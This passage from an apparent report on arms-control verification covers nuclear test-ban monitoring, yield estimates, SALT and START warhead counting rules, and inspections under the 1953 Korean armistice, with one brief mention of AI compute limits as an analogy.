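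Still, the United States demanded fewer inspections as American scientists revised their estimates, which suggests that the concern about verification was at least partly real. The number the Soviet Union would accept hardly changed. Soviet negotiators had argued in 1959 that political considerations should determine the number, and Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying.

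A compromise at five would not necessarily have produced a total ban. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, a history published with the treaty text, lists other disagreements over the size of the area to inspect, the nationality of the inspectors and the criteria for choosing events. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed allowing an inspection only when stations could locate an event within an area of 200 square kilometres, and excluding any event deeper than 60 kilometres. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 metres down in New Mexico. Seismologists' first calculations put the explosion about 130 kilometres deep and outside the area that inspectors could have searched, so the Soviet rules would have counted it as an earthquake.

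The Senate was another obstacle. A treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators, and Richards and Zavales doubt that a total ban could have won enough support even if the governments had agreed on a number of inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and proposed to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments agreed on a text within ten days.

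The treaty has no verification clauses, and each party relies on national technical means. What the governments could detect only partly explains what they banned, because the treaty covers tests in outer space, which a Pentagon panel had reported in 1962 would be hard to detect. American laboratories were already developing satellites to detect such tests, which may have reassured officials. The governments may also have tolerated more doubt about space because they had less need to test there.

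### What the omission allowed

Before the 1958 conference, there had been only one fully contained underground test. In the three decades after the talks failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed 96 explosions between 1965 and 1988 at Shagan River, part of the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China, which did not sign the treaty, continued for some years, and China held the last atmospheric test in 1980.

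American officials had planned to continue testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on several conditions, including an extensive underground programme, and Kennedy agreed. According to the U.S. Department of State, preparations for larger underground tests began in August 1963, the month the three governments signed. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had turned the public against testing, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) observed that the test treaties signed by then had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs.

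Despite the treaty's rule about debris, both superpowers conducted underground tests that vented radioactive gas and particles across borders. The debris was comparatively easy to detect, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments avoided publicly criticizing each other over these possible breaches.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. *A Guide to the Nuclear Arms Control Treaties* (Thomson, 1999) describes this limit as the result of a long argument in Washington. Henry Kissinger and the negotiators wanted a lower limit, while the Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, wanted a higher one. At 150 kilotons the United States could still test warheads for most of the missions it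 planned for its long-range missiles.

The treaty created a new measurement problem. Under a total ban a monitor only has to show that an explosion took place, but under a limit the monitor also has to estimate its size. Seismologists do this with the formula

m = a + b·log₁₀(Y)

where m is the magnitude of the seismic signal and Y is the yield in kilotons. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which each whole step means a wave ten times as large. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at a given site, and b describes how quickly the magnitude rises with yield. Richards and Zavales give these values for the main American and Soviet sites:

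| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, in wet volcanic rock | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Balapan area, Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

The size of an explosion's seismic signal depends on the test site. Some rock turns more of the energy into seismic waves, so the same bomb produces a signal fourteen times as large in granite as in loose sediment. The Earth's interior also absorbs more of the waves under some regions than under others.

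Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons at Balapan. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An American analyst who knows only the Nevada formula calculates (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67, which corresponds to a yield of about 465 kilotons. The lawful test appears to be about three times the limit. The same mistake would make a 60-kiloton test look like 200 kilotons.

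Errors of this kind contributed to accusations of cheating. Some Soviet tests seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit when analysts used a formula based on American tests in Nevada. Thomson writes that by the early 1980s there was seismic evidence of Soviet tests significantly above the limit, but not enough for the US government to "clearly assert" a violation. The Soviet government said it was observing the limit.

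Analysts at the time could not look up the right formula, because the table's value for Balapan dates from 1992. The treaty's protocol provided for exchanges of geological data and for calibration shots, explosions that would show how strong a signal each site produced. But these exchanges could not begin until the treaty was ratified. The United States put off ratification partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, and the delay held back information that might have resolved those doubts.

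The same geology would have affected the underground limit of magnitude 4.75 that the two sides discussed in 1960. That magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at Balapan, so the limit would have been about four times as strict at the Soviet Union's main site. A limit in kilotons would avoid this unfairness but be harder to check than a limit in magnitude.

### Real doubts and convenient ones

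The Reagan administration sought better verification of the 1974 treaty, but the Soviet Union refused until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In August and September 1988 each country exploded a bomb at its own test site while specialists from the other measured the yield. They recorded the shock wave in the rock with instruments close to the bomb and compared the results with distant seismic readings. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new protocols based on this Joint Verification Experiment, and the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none. Thomson records one Russian measurement of an American test in 1992, after which both countries suspended testing.

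*The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, an article in *Science and Global Security*, disputes that doubts about yields justified this long delay. It argues that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring procedures and then treated them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification as a whole. It concludes that the main obstacle to further limits was the unwillingness of several administrations to consider ending the development of new warheads. One of the two institutions behind the article, the Natural Resources Defense Council, is an advocacy group and was not a neutral observer.

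The sceptics had a reasonable case about the 1974 treaty itself. Thomson explains that the Soviet Union was rapidly building missiles with several warheads each, and that no seismic station outside the country could show whether a declared 150-kiloton test was really 200 or 300 kilotons. A factor-of-three difference between sites was a real scientific problem, which direct measurements helped to solve.

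However, the uncertainty about yields was a poor argument against a total ban. If all explosions are illegal, a monitor does not need to know whether one released 150 kilotons or 300. The monitor only has to detect and identify it, and seismologists had made great progress in doing this for small explosions. In the 1970s, a ban on tests of ten kilotons or more would have been much easier to check than the governments' choice of 150 kilotons might suggest. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could identify shallow events of magnitude 4.5, although the network needed more stations in Eurasia. The formula converts that magnitude to about five kilotons in Nevada and little more than one at Balapan.

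The remaining argument against a total ban is that some explosions are too small for any network to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that seismic networks could identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. Hiding a test, for instance in Latter's cavity, would raise the size at which monitors could be confident. The agency accepted that some tests would always be too small to catch, but pointed out that a total ban could serve American interests if its benefits outweighed the harm from those tests.

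### The 1996 comprehensive ban

When President Carter reopened negotiations on a total ban in 1977, the most important American objections came from the Joint Chiefs and the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, who wanted to continue small tests to confirm that stored warheads still worked. In 1978 the Department of Energy told Congress that it needed to test at yields of at least three to five kilotons. It based this figure on the needs of the arsenal, so better seismographs would not have changed it. The negotiations lost momentum in the later years of Carter's presidency.

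In 1988, six countries proposed amending the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests. They gathered enough support to force a conference, which met in January 1991. Amendments require the consent of all three original parties, and the United States announced that it would block any change.

Meanwhile, as Daley notes, the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body attached to the disarmament talks in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Formal negotiations on the treaty began in January 1994. Parts of its seismic network were already working in 1995, a year before governments had a final text.

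The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size. Its monitoring system has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the atmosphere and 11 that detect sound under water. Richards and Zavales report an estimate from the early 2000s that the primary stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. Under the formulas used to convert magnitude to yield, that is roughly 150 tons of TNT in Nevada and 25 tons at Balapan, although seismologists derived the formulas from much larger explosions. In Nevada-type rock, a cavity that weakened the signal tenfold would make a test of more than one kiloton look like one of 150 tons.

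Once the treaty is in force, any party may request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, based on evidence from the network or from its own sensors. Under the treaty's "green light" rule, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must vote for the inspection within 96 hours. The treaty sets no annual quota like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed over.

No party can use this right yet, because the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, including the five recognised nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan. India refused to support the final text in Geneva. Any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect, for reasons that may have nothing to do with detection. Several have still not ratified it, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in October 1999.

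Shortly before that vote, Spring (1999) set out the opponents' case in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He argued that monitors could not reliably detect very small tests, and cited press reports that American intelligence agencies could not tell whether Russia had conducted one that September. He also predicted that Russia or China would veto any punishment in the UN Security Council, and believed that the United States could not keep its arsenal safe and reliable without tests. Government officials replied that computer models, laboratory experiments and close inspection of old warheads could replace tests. Better seismographs would weaken only Spring's objection about detection.

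The timing also suggests that detection was not the main obstacle for most of this period. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard Washington set in 1963, but a comprehensive treaty took almost three more decades. It came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Washington and Moscow had stopped testing, and many states without nuclear weapons had pressed for a ban during the 1995 negotiations to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better detection may still have been necessary. Without a credible monitoring system, opponents would have had a much stronger argument in the 1990s, and some governments might not have signed.

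Gallagher and Krass's prediction fits the American debate rather well. In 1960 the United States was willing to leave underground explosions below about 20 kilotons out of the treaty because it could not identify them. By 1999 critics objected that the monitoring system might miss explosions a hundred times smaller. But the later treaty also bans those small explosions, so its critics had some reason to ask for more sensitive detection than the 1960 proposal required.

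## Counting what can be seen: missile launchers and warheads

In the test-ban talks, governments left underground explosions out of the treaty because they could not agree how to monitor them. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union instead limited missile launchers, meaning land-based silos and submarine launch tubes, as a proxy for nuclear warheads. Satellite images could show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads were inside each missile. Some proposed AI agreements would similarly limit computing power as a proxy for what an AI system can do.

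*The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for the US Congress, attributes the choice to limit launchers rather than warheads only "in part" to what the two sides could monitor. The Nixon administration also wanted to keep adding warheads, and a limit on launchers let it do so.

### What the launcher limits allowed

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The five-year Interim Agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, the United States could have 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union 1,618. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 launchers on submarines, while the United States had 656 and could add some more.

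American officials accepted lower numbers because the United States had more accurate missiles and was ahead in multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. A missile with MIRVs carries several of them on a small upper stage, called a bus, which releases them in turn towards separate targets. SALT I did not limit MIRVs, the total number of warheads or the modernisation of missiles.

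The effect is easiest to see if the number of launchers stays fixed. In 1972 the United States had 1,710, enough for 1,710 warheads at one per missile. The following year Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, gave the planned number of missiles with MIRVs as 550 Minuteman missiles in silos and 496 Poseidon missiles in submarines. Lowenthal reports that a Minuteman III carried three warheads and a Poseidon nine or ten. If the other 664 launchers held missiles with a single warhead, the total would be

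(550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 664 = 7,274

The United States could thus have more than four times as many warheads without building a launcher or breaking the agreement. *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a secret State Department memorandum, gave a similar figure, forecasting that the American force would exceed 7,000 reentry vehicles by 1976.

MIRVs also made it more attractive to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Submarines at sea would survive such an attack, so some American officials thought the danger was exaggerated. A cap on launchers did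 nothing to discourage either side from putting more warheads on each missile.

American officials had foreseen this. Gerard Smith, who led the US delegation, told the National Security Council in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, takes its title from the remark. Also in 1969, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that if the Soviet Union put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, the SS-9, 400 of them could deliver 3,200 warheads against American silos.

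In 1972 this was still a distant prospect. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended SALT I by pointing out that the permitted American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against about 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The administration's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) anticipated critics' reply that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in numbers of missiles. The Soviet Union did catch up in MIRVs. It began testing them in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and according to Kieninger it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. By 1982 each side had roughly 7,500 warheads on ballistic missiles.

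SALT I put a ceiling on Soviet missile silos, which the Soviet Union had been building rapidly since the mid-1960s. The launcher limits also shaped the political argument in Washington. Marshall Wright, an official responsible for relations with Congress, predicted that most Americans would ask why their country had fewer launchers. The agreement counted launchers, although a comparison of warheads would have favoured the United States.

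### The offers of April 1970

Before SALT I, the two governments had discussed banning MIRVs. Such a ban could cover flight tests, production, deployment or some combination of them, and a rival can monitor some of these much more easily than others. Radar can track flight tests, and a country needs many of them before it can rely on a new missile. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave the Senate an estimate of 20 to 30 in 1979. Production is harder to monitor because it takes place indoors. Lowenthal notes that outsiders may detect raw materials arriving at a factory and workers changing shifts, but they cannot tell what the factory makes. Once a missile is deployed in its silo, the nose cone hides the number of warheads.

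Ronald Spiers argued in his memorandum of 13 March 1970, a month before formal negotiations began in Vienna, that a ban on deployment alone would require "highly intrusive" random inspections of missile warheads, which the other side would "almost certainly" not accept. He recommended a ban on flight tests instead. It would have to cover every kind of multiple reentry vehicle, and it would work better if the two countries confined missile tests to agreed ranges and announced them beforehand. The Defense Department thought a test ban was impractical because Soviet tests of an SS-9 with three warheads had already gone too far.

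Nixon had asked for four possible negotiating positions. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, which records his instructions, shows that only one of the four banned MIRVs. The offer that reached Vienna in April did propose a ban, and the Soviet delegation answered with a different one:

| | American offer | Soviet offer | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed | Radar and satellites |
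| Production | Allowed | Banned | Only from inside the factories |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned | Only by examining missiles in their launchers |
| On-site inspection | Required | None | |

Moscow had two good reasons to refuse the American terms. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968 and finished successfully in the summer of 1970, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. The American offer would have allowed the United States to manufacture and store thousands of MIRVs, ready to mount on missiles if the agreement collapsed, while the Soviet Union could not have run the flight tests it needed to develop its own. The Soviet Union would also have had to let foreign inspectors examine its most secret weapons.

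Washington also had good reason to refuse the Soviet terms, which banned producing MIRVs and installing them on missiles but allowed flight tests. Radar could follow the tests, but nobody could observe production or installation from outside. The Soviet Union could have perfected its MIRVs in legal tests, and American intelligence would then have had no reliable way to find out whether it was producing them or had installed them.

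The two offers could have been combined into a ban on tests, production and deployment that did not require on-site inspection. The test ban would have given each side something to monitor. The production ban would have stopped the United States from stockpiling weapons that the Soviet Union could not develop. The bargain would still have been unequal, because the United States would have kept the knowledge from its own tests.

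### Whether inspection was the real obstacle

Raymond Garthoff, a senior member of the American delegation, believed such a ban had been possible. He told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the delegation had asked Washington to add a production ban to the American offer, but not to drop the inspection demand. Washington refused, and without a production ban, Garthoff said, the offer was "on the face of it unacceptable to the Soviets". Senior Soviet officials had told him they thought their government would have accepted a test ban, even though it would have left the United States ahead.

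Kissinger maintained that the Soviet leadership was not ready to ban MIRVs. Kieninger rejects this as an explanation of the American position and argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted their own proposal for a ban to fail. The White House needed to propose one because the Senate had voted 72 to 6 to suspend new strategic deployments. In Kieninger's account, Kissinger added on-site inspection and left production out of the ban so that Moscow would refuse.

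Several documents support this claim about motive. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger by telephone that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". Nixon had already forbidden Smith to present a plan for freezing missile launchers while banning MIRVs and missile defences. Spiers's memorandum shows that at least part of the government knew in March 1970 that inspection would probably be unacceptable and had an alternative that did not need it, although it does not show that Kissinger read it. After the first exchanges in Vienna, Smith asked for more room to explore Soviet reactions. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, a guide to the records, dates his request to 20 May and notes that Kissinger called a meeting to discuss it. This fits Garthoff's recollection that the delegation wanted to test the Soviet position, though the guide does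 not mention a production ban.

Strong evidence also comes from people outside the delegation. John McCloy chaired a committee that advised the president on arms control and included former secretary of state Dean Rusk. In a letter to Nixon of 1 December 1970, declassified with a reply from Kissinger (1970), the committee repeated its June conclusion that inspection would have "very doubtful value" in making the United States more confident of Soviet compliance. It thought monitoring Soviet tests would be enough, provided the tests stopped before the Soviet Union had a more accurate weapon than the existing SS-9. The committee also pointed out that the United States had never proposed a MIRV ban without on-site inspection. In its view, the American offer did not meet either side's minimum need for assurance against cheating.

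Some officials, however, had doubts about monitoring. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, warned that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his agency had to search. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* also record his view that the United States would probably have timely warning of cheating large enough to change the strategic balance. The Pentagon worried that the Soviet Union might secretly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down warheads, in which case the United States might need MIRVs to get through. Spiers wanted to combine a MIRV ban with a low limit on ABM systems and their radars because the limit might have eased that worry, which inspecting missiles for extra warheads would not have done.

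The evidence about Moscow is much thinner. In his 24 December reply to McCloy, Kissinger wrote that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" about their own proposal and had shown no sign that it was more than a formality. Kissinger had an interest in saying so, but the Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs at the preliminary talks in Helsinki the year before either. Spiers had warned that Moscow might not accept a ban that prevented it from catching up. Even McCloy's committee, which thought agreement was still possible, admitted that it could not judge ultimate Soviet attitudes. Garthoff's Soviet informants may have been right about their leaders, but nobody had made the offer they were judging.

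In May 1973 Kissinger proposed a similar arrangement, under which the Soviet Union would stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had deployed. Brezhnev flatly rejected it, and Kissinger privately called the American stance "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The refusal shows that Soviet leaders would not accept every freeze that left them behind. It is weaker evidence about 1970, when a ban could have stopped most American MIRVs before deployment.

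The documents show that American officials had described a way to check a ban without inspection, and that Nixon did not want a ban in any case. This makes it hard to believe that the United States insisted on inspection because it saw no alternative. It is unknown whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to a ban, partly because the White House would not let American negotiators find out. The opportunity was also brief, because once the United States completed its tests that summer, a ban on flight tests would have restricted it very little, and the Soviet Union had less reason to accept one.

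### How SALT II counted missiles

Once both countries were building MIRVs, negotiators could only try to limit them. SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in 1979, allowed each side a combined total of 2,250 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. At most 1,200 of the launchers could hold ballistic missiles with MIRVs, and at most 820 of those could be on land. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly observed its limits for several years.

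To apply the limit on MIRVs, each side had to know which of the other's launchers to count. The Soviet Union had tested three of its land-based missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, with a single warhead and with several. The United States argued that nobody could tell the versions apart once they were in their silos, and after long resistance the Soviet Union accepted a counting rule that officials summarised as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". Under this rule, if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit, whatever was inside it.

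The two countries also recorded the largest number of warheads they had tested on each type of missile. The number was ten for the Soviet SS-18 and seven for the American Minuteman III. The United States declared that its Minuteman missiles carried only three and that it would not increase the number. The Soviet Union could not look inside the missiles to confirm this.

Lowenthal worked out what would happen if a future treaty limited warheads and counted every missile at its tested maximum:

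| Missile | Number deployed | Warheads actually carried | Warheads under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The SS-18 figure assumes 14 warheads, because in later tests the missile reportedly went through the motions of releasing that many.

At the time, President Reagan was proposing a limit of 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles. That limit would allow 833 Minuteman missiles if each counted as three warheads, but only 357 if each counted as seven. The strict rule would have made the restriction much tighter than its text suggested. It would also have encouraged governments to load more warheads, as Lowenthal observed, because a missile carrying three would still count as seven. And if both sides ended up with fewer missiles, an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy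 in a first strike.

Aircraft were easier to count because satellites could photograph their shape when they were outdoors. SALT II required bombers with cruise missiles to look different from those without, so the United States added curved panels where the wings of its cruise-missile B-52s met the fuselage. The panels' only purpose was to make these bombers identifiable in Soviet satellite photographs. A government that secretly put cruise missiles on an unmarked bomber would still have gone undetected until someone saw the bomber loading or testing them.

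SALT II also tried to slow the replacement of old missiles with better ones by allowing each country to test and deploy only one new type of land-based missile. The negotiators agreed that an improved missile would count as a new type if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of fuel, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type.

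Analysts could not measure throw-weight as precisely as the rule required. Suppose they can estimate the throw-weight of any missile with a typical error of 5 per cent. They have to compare estimates for the old and new missiles, so the typical error in the comparison is about 7 per cent (√2 × 5). Even if the throw-weight has not changed, there is about a one-in-four chance that it will appear to have grown by more than the permitted 5 per cent. If it has grown by 10 per cent, there is about the same chance that it will appear legal.

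The estimate for the old missile can be harder to improve than the estimate for the new one. Lowenthal notes that once a missile is in service its owner tests it only occasionally, so foreign analysts have few new flights to study. In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed a mobile missile, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. The Reagan administration said it was an illegal second new type. The two governments disagreed partly over the SS-13's throw-weight.

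### The clause on encrypted test data

Analysts calculated throw-weight largely from test-flight telemetry, some of which the Soviet Union encrypted. The United States wanted to keep the telemetry readable, but neither government was willing to broadcast everything about its missiles, so SALT II prohibited encryption only when it "impedes verification".

Encryption impeded verification of some limits more than others. Radar could observe a bus releasing its warheads even if the missile's signals were unreadable, so encryption did little to hinder counting warheads. But analysts needed data from launch to reentry to estimate throw-weight. The number of tests a country encrypted also mattered. An observer who could read most of 25 flights might learn enough to ignore the rest, but the treaty did not specify how many had to be readable.

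Critics accused the Soviet Union of encrypting missile-test data to impede verification. Lowenthal reports that US officials denied the encryption had that effect, so under the treaty's wording there was no violation. Such complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum in which the two governments discussed compliance. The commission did not issue verdicts as a court would, so an accusation there led only to more negotiation.

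To show that Soviet encryption impeded verification, American representatives would have had to explain which signals they needed, revealing what American listening stations could and could not intercept. Soviet officials asked for this information. In 1984 the Reagan administration formally declared the encryption a violation, and the Soviet Union denied it. No one could judge the dispute without knowing what information American analysts were missing, which the American government had good reason to keep secret.

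### Cruise missiles at sea and bombs on aircraft

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991, they were already used to inspectors on missile bases under the INF Treaty, but START did not limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. The American version, the Tomahawk, came in nuclear and conventional models that looked alike and fitted the same launchers. A limit on the nuclear ones would have required inspectors to tell them apart aboard warships. The US Navy would not allow such inspections, and it wanted many conventional Tomahawks.

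The Soviet Union, which had fewer such missiles and more reason to fear them, argued that inspectors could identify nuclear warheads with radiation detectors. In July 1989 American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council took a detector aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and picked up radiation from a cruise-missile warhead inside its launch tube. The experiment showed that an inspector standing next to a launcher could recognise a nuclear warhead, but not how to find missiles stored on land, which a crew could load later. The Navy was no more willing to admit inspectors afterwards.

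The governments dealt with these missiles in declarations outside the treaty. Each promised to announce every year how many it planned to deploy and to keep the number to 880 or fewer. The promises were political and came with no inspections. Two months after signing START, President George H. W. Bush announced that US ships would no longer carry nuclear Tomahawks in normal circumstances, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures. Bush's decision suggests that the Navy had objected to the inspectors at least as much as to the limit. But Bush also had a new reason to act, because an attempted coup in Moscow after the signing had raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear weapons.

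New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. For missiles, it counted the warheads actually on board. Inspectors visiting a base could choose a missile and count the objects under its nose cone, which were covered to hide their design. In 1970, Spiers had considered this kind of access almost certainly impossible to negotiate. The Congressional Research Service reports that during the treaty's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

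Bombers needed a different rule, because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on them. Counting the weapons aboard would usually have given zero, and counting what the bombers could carry would have given far more than crews had ready to use. New START counted each bomber as one warhead. A B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 40 B-52s could carry 800 weapons but count as only 40 warheads. A country with those bombers could meet the limit of 1,550 with 1,510 warheads on its missiles and 800 available for its bombers, or 2,310 in all.

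The negotiators had some reason to be lenient with bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a surprise attack, so a rule that favours them over missiles can make a first strike less likely. Inspectors would have needed access to each country's storage bunkers to count the bombs themselves, and New START did not provide it. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

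## Which places inspectors may visit: the Korean armistice and nuclear safeguards

Inspectors can count only what is in the places they may enter. New START, for example, kept them out of the bunkers that held bombs for aircraft. The Korean armistice of 1953 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 each ban an activity throughout a party's territory, but inspectors regularly visit only listed places, so a government can break the ban elsewhere.

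### Five ports on each side

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the Korean War but left the large forces of North Korea and China facing those of the United Nations Command, the American-led coalition that had fought for South Korea. Neither side wanted the other to use the pause to rearm, so paragraph 13(d) of *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) required both to stop bringing in "reinforcing combat aircraft, armored vehicles, weapons, and ammunition". They could replace equipment that was destroyed, worn out or used up, piece for piece, with items of the same type and effectiveness. Paragraph 13(c) also barred troop reinforcements, but let each side rotate up to 35,000 people into Korea a month as long as total arrivals never exceeded total departures.

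The ban covered all of Korea, but lawful replacements could enter only through five "ports of entry" on each side, some of them railway towns or airfields. The northern ports were Sinuiju, Manpo, Sinanju, Chongjin and Hungnam, and the southern ports were Inchon, Pusan, Kunsan, Taegu and Kangnung. Each side had to report every shipment, and a team of foreign officers at each port checked what arrived.

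The arrangement was unequal even though each side had the same number of ports. South Korea had sea on three sides and a closed front line on the fourth, so supplies for the United Nations Command had to come by ship or aircraft, mostly through a few large harbours. North Korea had a long land border with China and a short one with the Soviet Union, its two suppliers.

The agreement did allow inspections elsewhere. Ten mobile teams waited near Panmunjom, the village where the two sides met. Under paragraph 28, either side could request an inspection at any place outside the demilitarised zone where someone had reported a violation, and paragraph 42 required the inspectors to investigate "without delay". Neither side could use more than half of the teams at a time.

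The teams took their orders from the four-member Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. All four qualified as neutral because the agreement defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Every inspection team had the same even split, and the agreement gave no one a casting vote. Members who disagreed with their team could write their own reports, but these counted as "information only". The reports went to a Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman.

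In November 1951, during the armistice talks, *Memorandum by H. O. H. Frelinghuysen and Walter Treumann* (1951) advised the State Department that the Communist side would never let inspectors move freely enough to prevent evasion. It warned that the Communists could also rebuild military airfields under the guise of civilian repairs, and that even if inspectors reported a build-up, the UN would probably have to wait for an attack before responding with force. The memorandum recommended settling for inspection of the demilitarised zone alone if the talks were about to fail over the issue. It also mentioned American opposition to having inspectors around Pusan, so both sides were reluctant.

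### Apples at Sinuiju

The inspectors who went to North Korea in August 1953 saw very little. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, which draws on Swedish, Swiss and Korean accounts, reports that inspections required two hours' notice and covered the transports that North Korean officials announced. The officials withheld the original documents. At Manpo the team checked about four trains a week, and at Sinanju there was no traffic. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, joined an inspection at Sinuiju that November. His party of about 30, including interpreters and liaison officers, found boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another.

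The inspectors' findings always matched North Korea's declarations exactly. They would have matched if North Korea was complying, but also if it chose which trains the inspectors saw, so the match was almost worthless as evidence. UNIDIR warns that a state that breaks a treaty may even use inspections to claim a "clean bill of health".

The mobile teams had their main test at Uiju airfield, near Sinuiju. On 12 October 1953 the United Nations Command asked for an inspection there because of intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members argued that a side could refuse a mobile team, although the armistice did not say so, and then objected to a formal mistake in the request. When the team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area and found no crates.

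The dispute then turned to when the fighters had arrived, because the armistice allowed North Korea to keep aircraft that were already there. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight records, and the base commander refused. Czechoslovakia wanted the commission to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not agree, and the commission reported nothing.

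Deadlock could also frustrate the North. In August 1953, its representatives requested a mobile team to investigate complaints that the United Nations Command was obstructing a North Korean Red Cross delegation at prison camps in the South. The commission could not agree on the team's findings either. The commission used only four of its ten mobile teams in 1953, and the total later fell to six.

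North Korea very probably brought in aircraft illegally, although the evidence comes almost entirely from its opponents. Jonsson quotes James Lee, a former adviser to the United Nations Command, who refers to strong evidence that weapons and aircraft entered outside the designated ports. After the Command renounced paragraph 13(d) in June 1957, the American magazine TIME reported that the North had built railways around the ports and now had more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields. TIME claimed that the North had no jets when the war ended.

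A poorly preserved CIA file appears to record the delivery of about 200 crated aircraft, half of them MiG-15 fighters, before the armistice, and the arrival of some others in the weeks after it. It also suggests that the US Air Force had little proof of a violation at the time beyond a defector's testimony. Czechoslovakia's claim about Uiju may therefore have been partly true. But if the North had 500 jets by 1957, at least 300 must have arrived after the armistice, and according to the CIA file, the North never reported any aircraft to the commission.

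### Restrictions in the South

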